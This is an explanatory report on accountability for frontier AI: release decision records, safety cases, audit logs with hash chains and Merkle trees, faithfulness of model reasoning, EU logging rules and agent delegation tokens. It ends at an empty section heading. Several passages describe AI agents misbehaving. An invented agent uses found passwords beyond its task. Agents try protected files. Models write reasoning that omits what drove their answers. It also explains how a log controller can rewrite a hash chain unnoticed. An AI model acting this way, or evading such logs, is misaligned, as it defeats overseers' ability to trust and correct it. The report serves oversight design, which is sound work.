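The record also has to cover decisions made before the release. By the time of release, the developer has spent months and a great deal of money on the model, and customers may be waiting for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and want records of the earlier ones that made it inevitable. These include which training environments the developer filtered, which evaluations it ran and which incidents it classed as minor. A register of releases alone would have omitted OpenAI's decisions to start and restart the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

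Recording every decision could mean hundreds of records, so someone has to define which decisions are consequential enough to need one. If developers define this themselves, they can leave out awkward cases. The proposal sets a common minimum and leaves the rest to each sector.

### Who reads which part

Under the proposal, the full record goes to a supervisor, an independent team inside the developer with the power to halt certain actions. The public gets a summary showing that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The evidence stays with the supervisor, as do the challengers' names, so that a junior employee can object without being punished for it later. Military and intelligence programmes would follow the same rule. They could keep a record's contents secret, but never its existence.

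The proposal's weakness is that the supervisor it relies on does not exist. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues knew of no developer that had said who outside the company could stop it from training, using or releasing a model. For now, they ask only that developers keep records and publish summaries, which can begin without a supervisor. Until someone independent reads the full records, a summary is just another assurance from the company, though its detail makes it easier to disprove.

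### OpenAI's approval steps

OpenAI has published its approval procedure in some detail. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework covers severe risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In May 2026, OpenAI described the framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

Staff first run automated tests on a new model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model reaches a dangerous level of ability, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could occur, the protections against each route to harm, how well those protections work, the remaining risk and any limits of the information. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest better ones. The chief executive, or someone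 they designate, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group has no veto, and leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may reappoint them, so the people best placed to object to leadership's decisions depend on leadership for their seats.

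OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary, with limits on sensitive material. For major releases, OpenAI publishes the scope of the tests, the results and its reasons, with redactions where necessary. It also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection, but only if OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change.

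OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, adds a written justification for accepting the remaining risk. The justification must include foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold. This improves on a bare statement that a model is safe, because it gives a later reader something to check.

Several of the five fields remain partly or wholly blank. Neither document requires a separate person to raise objections or anyone to answer them in writing. An outsider can't tell whether the chief executive or a designated colleague made a particular decision. The May document makes two companies responsible for compliance, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union, whereas Rosenbacke and colleagues want a person to be responsible. Neither document addresses whether OpenAI could withdraw a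 release.

OpenAI publishes test results and reasons but does not promise to disclose who decided or whether anyone objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a public summary that would identify the decision owner and disclose whether anyone objected, while leaving the evidence with the supervisor. A reader trying to judge a release would want some information of both kinds.

### Safety cases for training runs

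The evidence field can hold a safety case, a type of document long used by engineers in other industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. For example, a developer might claim that an agent cannot reach the internet during training, and support this with smaller claims about the network, the sealed test environment and the monitoring, each with test results attached. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage AI companies to write and share safety cases. A decision record also shows who accepted the safety case's argument and who disputed it.

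On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The company said it was building towards full safety cases.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 on these guidelines, describes the steps. Once the safety case is ready, another employee looks for flaws in it and independently assesses the risk in a "dissent report", to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance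 reviews. The board's committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If a new problem might undermine the argument in the safety case, the company must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

These guidelines come much closer to the proposed record, especially on objections, because any one of the three vetoes is enough to block approval. But the vetoes are a weaker check when their holders answer to one another. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article from July 2026, reported that OpenAI had put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, who reported to the chief research officer. In September, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them.

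| Field | OpenAI's release procedure (2025 and May 2026) | OpenAI's training guidelines (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Safety case covering training, containment and monitoring |
| Objections | The advisory group can find safeguards insufficient, but nobody has to argue the other side | Dissent report, which the training team must answer |
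| Decision | Chief executive or a designated person | Senior leaders, each with a veto |
| Stopping and undoing | Conditions under which the justification might fail | Plan to pause affected runs, and an automatic pause if staff miss a priority alert |
| What followed | Periodic decision on whether to update the model's report | Public findings after an investigation of a serious incident |

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards into stages for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The review before internal deployment matters most for record-keeping because it produces a decision that can be recorded before any customer has the model.

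Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the methods of safety engineering carry over to advanced AI. An engineer begins by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which it will operate. This is easier for train brakes than for a general-purpose model, which people will use in settings its developer never considered. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour appears at each level of ability. If these arguments will be weak for some years, it becomes more important to know who judged them good enough.

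### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of three developers. All three developers set conditions for halting development or deployment and said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

*All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison on the discussion site LessWrong, includes the provisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind that are closest to OpenAI's. Anthropic's policy at that time called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them. High-risk cases went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The affirmative case fills the record's evidence field, and the board and trust provide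 a forum above management. The February 2026 version of the policy added regular risk reports and external review.

Google DeepMind's policy called for "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. It gave as examples two safety councils at Google DeepMind "and/or" a compliance council at Google. The decision field would therefore name a body rather than a person, and the policy leaves open which body. None of these 2025 provisions calls for naming anyone who objected or stating whether the company could reverse its decision.

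### Time to build and time to check

Careful records take time, and release cycles have been getting shorter. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* quotes a memo by Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer: "we are training models at a much faster cadence". Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two numbers for each new generation of model. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access took to complete a predefined review of what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained. They chose the word "check" because a review can end, whereas understanding a model may never be complete.

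An invented example shows why the second number matters. A developer finishes a new model every 60 days, starting on day 60, and its only review team needs 90 days for each. The first review ends 90 days after the first model is ready. The second model waits 30 days for the team to be free, so its review ends 120 days after it is ready. The third takes 150 days and the fourth 180. In general, the review of model *n* ends 60 + 30*n* days after that model is ready. When the team finishes reviewing the fourth model, on day 420, the developer is finishing its seventh.

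Hiring more review teams would hold the delay at 90 days, but each model's successor would still be ready a month before reviewers had finished checking the original.

The paper calls the underlying problem "review debt", which builds up when a developer trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has adequately assessed the important uncertainties and incidents from the last one. It does not treat any ratio between the clocks as a threshold for danger, because a review's length does not show whether it was adequate. It proposes instead that the developer publish in advance a rule about what it must finish before the next big step. By contrast, under OpenAI's May framework, the company decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The successor may well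 have inherited the faults that the update would have described.

Developers could easily manipulate both clocks by starting the first one late or defining the review so narrowly that it ends on time. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the supervisor to keep the clocks and the raw timestamps. Until a supervisor exists, the developer would keep them itself, disclose that it does so, and publish its definitions.

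### An invented release decision

Suppose a developer named Tarn has built a coding agent, Tarn 4, and wants to offer it to businesses from its own servers. In tests in January, the agent used passwords it had found in files in 4 of 200 tasks, though nobody had told it to. After engineers retrained it, it did so in 1 of the same 200 tasks. Helen Marsh, the chief operating officer, has to decide whether to release it.

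| Field | Full record | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Tarn's evaluation team: 4 of 200 tasks before the fix, 1 of 200 after. Outside review team: 11 of 400 new tasks after the fix | A record exists. Tarn is withholding the results until October because they describe a weakness |
| Objections | On 24 February a security engineer, whom the record names, asked for tests on new tasks and a delay until someone could explain the behaviour. Marsh accepted the first request and overrode the second, with written reasons | Someone challenged the decision before Marsh took it |
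| Decision | Helen Marsh, 6 April: release with access to stored passwords switched off | Helen Marsh, 6 April: release with restrictions |
| Stopping and undoing | Tarn can shut the agent down in 12 minutes, as outside observers confirmed on 2 April. It cannot undo changes to customers' code | Withheld until October, for the same reason |
| What followed | 5 May: the agent asked a customer's employee for a password in a chat and used it beyond the task. Tarn suspended the chat feature | Tarn suspended one feature after an incident |

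The engineer's objection was sound. The team had designed its fix around the first 200 tasks, so success on those tasks was weak evidence that it would work on others. On the new tasks, the agent misused passwords 2.75% of the time, no better than the original 2%. A record that stopped at the January tests would have made the fix look successful.

Marsh refused a longer delay because the review team had seen no misuse in a further 400 tasks with access to stored passwords switched off. She also recorded that this result is still compatible with a true misuse rate of up to about 0.75%.

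The May incident leads to a review. Under the proposal, the reviewers judge the decision rather than its outcome. They ask whether Marsh disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and left the critic alone. She did all of this, so she can defend her decision with her own record. The reviewers then trace the records back to November, when a training manager saw the agent use a stray password for the first time, classed the incident as minor and gave no reason. That decision is harder to defend, and the reviewers would not have found it in a record that began with the release.

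Tarn ran up review debt even though checking its model took less than a third as long as building it. Tarn built the model in 162 days, from 1 September to 10 February, and the outside team checked it in 50 days. Tarn had promised not to start training a new generation while a finding about unauthorised access had neither an explanation nor a signed acceptance of the risk, but it began training Tarn 5 on 9 March, 28 days before Marsh signed.

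### Ritual, defensive choices and exposed weaknesses

An AI developer's staff could keep excellent records about their models after they have stopped thinking about the risks. Aerossurance's *Culpable Culture of Compliance?* (2016) repeats a warning from an official accident report that stressing compliance without considering risk can create a culture that undermines safety. The report concerned a bosun on the bulk carrier *Cape Splendor*, which was at anchor off Western Australia in October 2014. He went down the ship's ladder to fish and fell into the sea, and a three-day search did not find him.

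Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this danger. They cite research on organisations that adopt respectable procedures and carry on as before, and their tests require things that filling in forms doesn't automatically produce, such as a changed decision. A determined manager could still arrange for colleagues to raise easy objections and then accept them. A supervisor reading the full record would probably notice this, but a member of the public who sees only the number of changed decisions would not, so an outsider needs to sample the cases behind that number.

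Records can also lead people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. An executive at an AI company could similarly block a useful medical model because nobody investigates a product that did not launch. Reviewing the process rather than the result reduces this pressure, though Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that it does not remove it. Recording refusals and delays as well as approvals would help, since excessive caution would then be documented too. An employee who expects a court to read the file one day may also telephone a colleague instead of writing a warning down, which is harder to prevent.

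Finally, a record of a model's faults helps anyone who wants to exploit them, and a published list of who holds which powers shows outsiders whom to pressure. Publishing only part of the record solves most of the first problem but little of the second, because that part names the decision owner. Knowing that Helen Marsh approved a restricted release on 6 April would hardly help an attacker. The engineer's objection would have led an attacker to look for stored passwords, but Tarn can publish the objection once it has fixed the fault.

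## Logs of what an AI system did and why

A decision record covers what people decided about an AI system. To find out what the system did afterwards, an inspector needs an audit log, a time-ordered record of what the system received, did and caused. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the invented example of a firm whose AI agent summarises documents and emails them to outsiders. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". On 6 March the agent emails an attachment to a press address. What the logs contain and who wrote them determine whether anyone can tell if a person approved that email.

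### What a log has to contain

The table lists what an outsider needs to reconstruct an action. The last column shows these items for a different email in Zhao's example, one that somebody did approve, with a few details added.

| Item | What the log records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The request, and whatever the agent read, with its source | A request to send a summary, and the folder it came from |
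| Model and version | The model, the agent software and the tools, each with its version | Document agent 2.4.1 and the model it runs on |
| Instructions in force | Standing instructions, permissions and policies, each with its version | Version 3 of a policy requiring prior approval of external emails with attachments |
| Tool calls | Each action the agent proposed and each one that ran, with exact settings | Send email, with the recipient's address and a code identifying the attachment |
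| Approvals | Who approved what, and when | The user Alvarez, at 10:02:11, for this recipient and attachment |
| Overrides | Anyone who blocked, changed or overruled a step | None |
| Result | What changed outside the system | The mail server delivered the email at 10:02:15 |

The exact settings of an action are easy to leave out of a log, but "sent an email" is of little use to an inspector without the recipient. Zhao points out that a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, sets seven minimum fields for an agent's log but does not require such details.

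*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records the action a model proposed separately from the command that ran, because other software can change or block the action in between. It also records whether the agent was working on a test system or a live one, which is one of the first things people would ask after an agent deleted a company's database. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes that logs show which rules applied to an action, where the system checked them, what the outcome was and how the system responded.

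Logs should also record blocked attempts. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a logging system that by default keeps no permanent record of actions it refuses. If an agent tried to change forty protected files before finding an unprotected one, the log would contain only the successful change, and an inspector would miss the best warning that something was wrong.

### Why the system that acted should not write the log

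According to Kroll, a record is useful only if it is faithful when it is made and nobody can change it unnoticed before the review. Oversight that lets the party under review fake compliance, he writes, "is no oversight at all".

Most agents' logs fail the first condition, or at least give outsiders no way to check whether they meet it. The harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools, usually writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the log in each one. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

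Logs can have gaps that nobody intended. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made, with no sign that they were missing. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of the 365 records they had not altered would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

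The researchers' remedy is to have software outside the harness's control keep a second record of the traffic to and from the model, the processes that start and the files that change. A program then compares this record with the harness's own. Anything missing from the harness's record is an omission, and anything that appears only there is an invention or an alteration. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. An earlier test shows why the rules should be fixed first. The comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers added exemptions, some of which they wrote after reading those records.

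The runs lasted seven minutes at most, so the method has not yet been shown to work on agents that run for days. It also depends on the honesty of the operator, who runs the second recorder. For one set of runs, Dai and colleagues could check this against the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched.

Three systems at Zhao's firm keep logs: the agent, the server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through. For the approved email, all three logs agree. For the email to the press, the agent's log contains a confirmation click in its own chat window and the gateway's log records the delivery, but the server's log has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's statement under the firm's own policy. In a third case, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour while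 moving data. Zhao would leave that email undecided, since an approval may have existed, and report the lost log as a separate failure.

Proving the statement true is much harder. An auditor would need an approval for every email in the period and good reason to believe that no email had bypassed the gateway.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

An accurate log can still be altered after it is written. The usual protection relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short, fixed-length code called a hash. Changing a single letter produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32-byte hashes.

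In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash stored with entry i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Suppose someone edits the second entry of a four-entry log to hide the email to the press. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
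| 1. Agent receives a request | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Agent emails ~~the press~~ a lawyer | a904 | 52fb |
| 3. Gateway delivers the email | e3d8 | 0b67 |
| 4. Agent closes the task | 19ac | d4f1 |

Entries 3 and 4 have the same text as before, but their hashes change because each hash depends on the one above it. A checker who recomputes the chain from the top finds the first mismatch at entry 2.

Someone who controls the whole log can get around this by also replacing the last three hashes. The new chain is then consistent, and only a person who already holds the old final hash, 19ac, can tell that the log was changed. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore describes a system that lets operators copy the latest hash to storage that nobody can overwrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that outsiders must still trust the operator when the operator runs an append-only log in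 its own environment.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the chain on a log of 10,000 entries, tampering at ten positions in turn. Plain logging revealed none of the tampering. The chain revealed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, because no later entry depended on it.

### Merkle trees and published roots

To check a single entry in a hash chain, an outsider has to work through every entry between it and a hash they trust. A Merkle tree reduces this work. The logging software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, called the root, remains.

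To prove that entry 3 is in a log of eight entries, the operator gives the checker the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The checker hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each of the three hashes in that order. If the final result equals the root, the checker knows, without seeing the other seven entries, that entry 3 was in the log when the operator computed that root.

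Doubling the length of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Zhang measured 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries.

All this depends on a root that the operator cannot secretly replace. Two companies could agree, before any dispute, on a timestamping service to hold it. If they have not, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. For 100,000 log entries, they put the cost of publishing a root after every 100 entries at $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. A published root also exposes an operator who shows two people different histories, even if each history is internally consistent. Entries written since the last published root remain open to tampering, so publishing more often leaves fewer entries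 that can be rewritten.

With a trusted root, an inspector can be confident that nobody has changed an entry since the operator published it, but the entry may have been false from the start. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit or invent material as it wrote 28 records, and all 28 passed verification by the harness's own hash chain. Zhang, whose system uses a Merkle tree, says it records what agents claim to have done.

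The tree cannot show that the log is complete either. Zhao proves this by imagining two versions of the same month. In one, the agent sent two approved emails and logged them both. In the other, it also sent a third email without approval and did not log it. Both versions produce the same log, hashes and root, so an inspector would need another source to tell them apart, such as the records of a mail gateway run by a different team.

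These protections add little processing time or storage. Zhang's system took between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds for a typical action and handled about 400 actions a second on a desktop computer, though it offers no defence against someone with full control of the machine. The system of Bindschaedler and colleagues took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging, so a million entries would fill about half a gigabyte. A company therefore has a weak case for objecting to tamper-evident logs on grounds of speed. A second writer takes more work to set up, because someone has to install it where the agent cannot avoid it and put different people in control of it.

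### What a model's written reasons are worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, though that text may not explain why they acted. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) includes reasoning traces among the records to keep. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave them out, partly because they raise privacy and property concerns and model providers may forbid customers to log them.

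The larger problem is that a model's written account of its reasoning can be inaccurate. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

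Planting hints in questions is a harsh test of whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead used ordinary questions in opposite pairs, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse. Some models gave the same answer to both and wrote a plausible argument each time, so at least one argument was a rationalisation. This happened on 13% of pairs with GPT-4o mini but 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. METR found in 2025 that models nearly always revealed that they had used a hint when it was too complicated to use without working it out in writing. Written reasoning seems most informative when the model needed it to reach the answer, and least informative about simple influences like a name or a flattering remark.

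In 2026, Dai and colleagues ran a related test on newer models, asking three AI examiners to read agents' records, quote the passages behind their conclusions and label where each passage came from. The examiners overstated, by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that rested on more than the agent's own words. Between 4% and 15% of the passages they quoted did not exist. The examiners had access to the right material and often reached the right conclusion, but still misdescribed what supported it.

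Suppose, as a rough estimate, that there is an even chance that a hint drove a model's answer, and that the model's reasoning mentions such a hint 25% of the time when it did and never when it did not. The probability that the hint drove the answer then rises to 100% if the reasoning mentions it, but falls only to about 43% if it does not. A hiring system's explanation that refers to an applicant's age is therefore strong evidence that age mattered, but one that omits age is very weak evidence that it did not. The 25% figure is based on 2025 models, which are now old, and the figure for a current model may be quite different.

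A better check is to rerun the decision many times from the logged inputs with one fact changed, since models do not always give the same answer twice. This is possible only if the log holds the full inputs and the developer has kept that version of the model. Kroll warns, however, that changing only a person's race or gender produces an artificial case, because so much else in a file is correlated with them.

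### The EU's logging rules

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Under Article 12, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the logs must show when each use took place, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result (datenschutz-notizen, *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*). Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that built the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, though other laws can change the period.

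None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III uses in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. A system on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

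The articles do not prescribe hash chains or any similar protection, and Zhao notes that Article 12 does not establish which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Technical standards might fill some of these gaps, but the two main ones on logging were still awaiting approval in September 2026. Many agents will fall outside the rules, probably including the one that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, because the Act's coverage depends on a system's use rather than its ability to act alone.

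Six months is also short for harms that take time to notice. A job applicant who learns a year later that a system had been rejecting people like her may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log. The 2026 amendments help in some cases by letting the EU's AI Office order the companies it supervises to keep data it needs to check compliance.

### Personal data

Keeping full logs for longer would create a privacy problem. An email agent's full log contains the emails themselves, including those from people who never agreed to use the agent. European data protection law often gives people a right to have their data erased, but if the log is a hash chain, deleting an entry breaks the chain.

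An operator can make personal content erasable without breaking the log's hash chain by keeping that content outside the chain. The software encrypts the content, stores it separately and puts only a hash of it in the log. To erase the content, the operator destroys it or its decryption key. The *aiAuthZ* system keeps the original log entry and records the erasure as a new entry, and the chain still verifies. An inspector can then confirm that a decision was made and what its outcome was, but can no longer read the content behind it.

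The same separation lets an operator show an auditor part of a log. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, every entry has its own key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the rest. This works while the operator cooperates and chooses which keys to hand over. Anyone who obtained the key for a whole batch through a court order could read every entry in it.

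Both methods usually leave times and tool names readable, and these can reveal private information. For example, an entry showing that an agent contacted a cancer clinic at midnight can be revealing even when the message itself is hidden. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that destroying keys may not satisfy the law in every country. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields needed to test a claim.

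### Logs too long to read

An agent that runs for several days can take thousands of actions. A person who spent ten seconds on each log entry would need about 14 hours to read 5,000 entries, and a large company may run many such agents at once. Kroll observes that records which people ignore or never act on "do little to facilitate accountability". In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's engineers took two months to understand traffic they had already seen.

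Consistent fields make a log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted an incident in a simulated log and looked for the safety check that had assessed the harmful action. A plain text search returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct, while a search on the proper field returned only the correct entry. They wrote both the incident and the searches themselves, so a real investigation would be messier.

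AI systems can do much of the reading, but they are much worse at noticing when someone has altered a record. In tests by Dai and colleagues, AI examiners correctly named the fault an agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record, compared with 17% or less when they had only the finished code. One examiner flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones, while another flagged 85% and 42%. A panel of people did no better, flagging 37% of altered records and 10% of clean ones.

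Extra reading therefore does little to catch a doctored log. A program can compare every entry with a second writer's record, without anyone having to judge which passages look suspicious. People can then read the entries where the two records disagree, along with those for irreversible actions.

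## Tracing an AI agent's authority back to a person

A log may record that an agent bought $480 of train tickets but not who allowed it to. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. For example, a company might let a manager spend money, she might let an agent spend some of it, and that agent might pass part of the job to another agent. An inspector has to follow this delegation chain back from the purchase to the manager. The inspector also needs to know the scope of each grant, meaning the actions it permitted, its limits and its expiry.

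### Borrowed logins

The quickest way to let an agent work for a manager is to give it her password. The agent can then do everything she can, and every service it uses records its actions as hers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) calls the result a "black hole for accountability". If the agent makes a bad payment, the manager cannot prove that she did not make it herself, and if she did make it, she can blame the agent.

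The practice is common. *Back to the Future*, a post by the American standards agency NIST that draws on public comments, describes people giving agents both their personal and their work logins. Developers also give agents API keys, which are passwords for software. These keys often work for months and give broad access. Anyone who finds a key can use it, and people leave keys in configuration files and logs. Other agents run on an employee's own computer under the employee's account, which has much the same effect.

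A company can forbid its own staff to do any of this, but an online shop has little control over its customers. Some agents operate a browser by clicking and typing as a person would, and according to South, services find it nearly impossible to tell these agents' actions from the user's.

### Credentials that name both parties

The alternative builds on OAuth, the system that lets an app read a user's calendar without learning her password. She approves the request once, and a server issues the app a token, a signed piece of data that the app presents with its requests. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way to obtain tokens for both impersonation and delegation. An impersonation token identifies only the user to the service, while a delegation token also names whoever is acting for her, in a field called the actor claim.

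The table shows an invented token for an agent that books travel.

| Field | Content | Use to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Dana Okafor, manager | The person whose authority the agent is using |
| Actor | Booking agent 7 | The software that made the request |
| Audience | The rail company's booking service | The only service that should accept the token |
| Scope | Buy rail tickets, up to $500 | What the agent may do |
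| Expiry | 10:15 today | When the token stops working |

The token lasts minutes, although the grant behind it may last months. The agent has to keep requesting new tokens, and the server can refuse each request if Okafor has withdrawn the grant. A stolen token also stops working within minutes.

Sometimes an agent's task requires more than its scope permits. OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a draft standard for handling this, using the example of an agent that pays suppliers. When the agent attempts a transfer above a set threshold, the system responds that a manager could approve it. The agent waits or does something else while the manager decides, and the system rechecks the request against its rules before any money moves. The approval has its own record, which an inspector can match to the payment.

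Chains of several agents are harder to record. When one agent passes work to another, the new token can name the second agent as the current actor and list the first as an earlier one. But Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, notes that the standard treats this list as "informational only", so the standard does not require the second agent's powers to be narrower than the first's. A flaw in the standard was also reported on the OAuth mailing list in February 2026. A compromised service in the middle of a chain could combine one task's proof of the manager's authority with another task's agent credential. The service would receive a properly signed token for a delegation that never happened, and an inspector would trace the action to the wrong person. Under Sweeney's draft, a server would sign a receipt for every step in the chain,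 so that a proof and a credential from different tasks would fail the check.

### Every grant in the chain must allow the action

An agent should be able to do only what every grant above it allows:

effective authority = grant 1 ∩ grant 2 ∩ … ∩ grant *n*

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets. Besanson calls this overlap "authority intersection" and includes it to stop agents from gaining powers by passing work to one another. For spending limits and expiry dates, the overlap is the lowest limit and the earliest date.

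Suppose Okafor's company lets her spend up to $10,000. She gives a purchasing agent $2,000 of that, and it gives a booking agent $500.

| Grant | Limit | What it covers | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company to Okafor | $10,000 | Anything her department needs | 31 December |
| Okafor to purchasing agent | $2,000 | Travel and stationery | 30 June |
| Purchasing agent to booking agent | $500 | Travel and software | 31 August |
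| **What the booking agent may do** | **$500** | **Travel** | **30 June** |

The booking agent's grant mentions software and runs until the end of August, but the purchasing agent had no power to grant either. Sweeney's draft is stricter and would have the server refuse the third grant, because each grant must be a strict subset of the one above it. A refusal alerts somebody to the mistake. If authority is instead silently limited to the overlap between the grants, the purchasing agent may continue as if it had delegated the software purchases.

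The payment system has to keep a running total against every grant in the chain, because grants that are each below a spending limit can exceed it together. The purchasing agent, for example, could use its $2,000 grant to create five booking agents with $500 each, for a total of $2,500. When a booking agent spends $480, the payment system also subtracts that sum from the purchasing agent's $2,000 and Okafor's $10,000.

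The rule becomes awkward when an agent works for a whole team. South says no popular protocol supports this arrangement. If ten people share a chat with an agent and only two are allowed to see salaries, the agent should leave salaries out of its answers there, even when one of those two asks.

### Revoking a grant in the middle

On 10 March, Okafor notices odd purchases and revokes the purchasing agent's grant. Her own $10,000 limit is unaffected. Nobody has changed the booking agent's own grant, but the agent loses all its authority because that grant no longer overlaps with any valid grant above it. If Okafor still wants it to book her travel, she has to authorise it directly. The revocation does not cancel tickets the agent has already bought.

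Whether the booking agent stops on 10 March depends on how the tokens work. If a central server checks every purchase, it can refuse the next one. Some newer tokens let an agent create a narrower version for another agent without contacting any server, which is faster and works across many organisations. The rail company can verify such a token by itself, but it may not be able to tell that Okafor cancelled a grant two steps up the chain. South calls revocation "a critical, and largely unsolved, problem" in these systems. Sweeney's draft therefore keeps a server involved at every step, even though this makes the system depend on that server.

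Short expiry times give limited protection because agents work quickly. An agent making 50 requests a second with a token that has 60 seconds left could make 3,000 more requests after its principal revoked the grant. A credential that works only 25 times would limit the agent to 25 requests, however fast it ran. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites a formal analysis by Parakhin in which limits of this kind cut unauthorised operations by a factor of 120. However, they require the agent to renew its credential more often.

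### When every permission is valid and the action is still wrong

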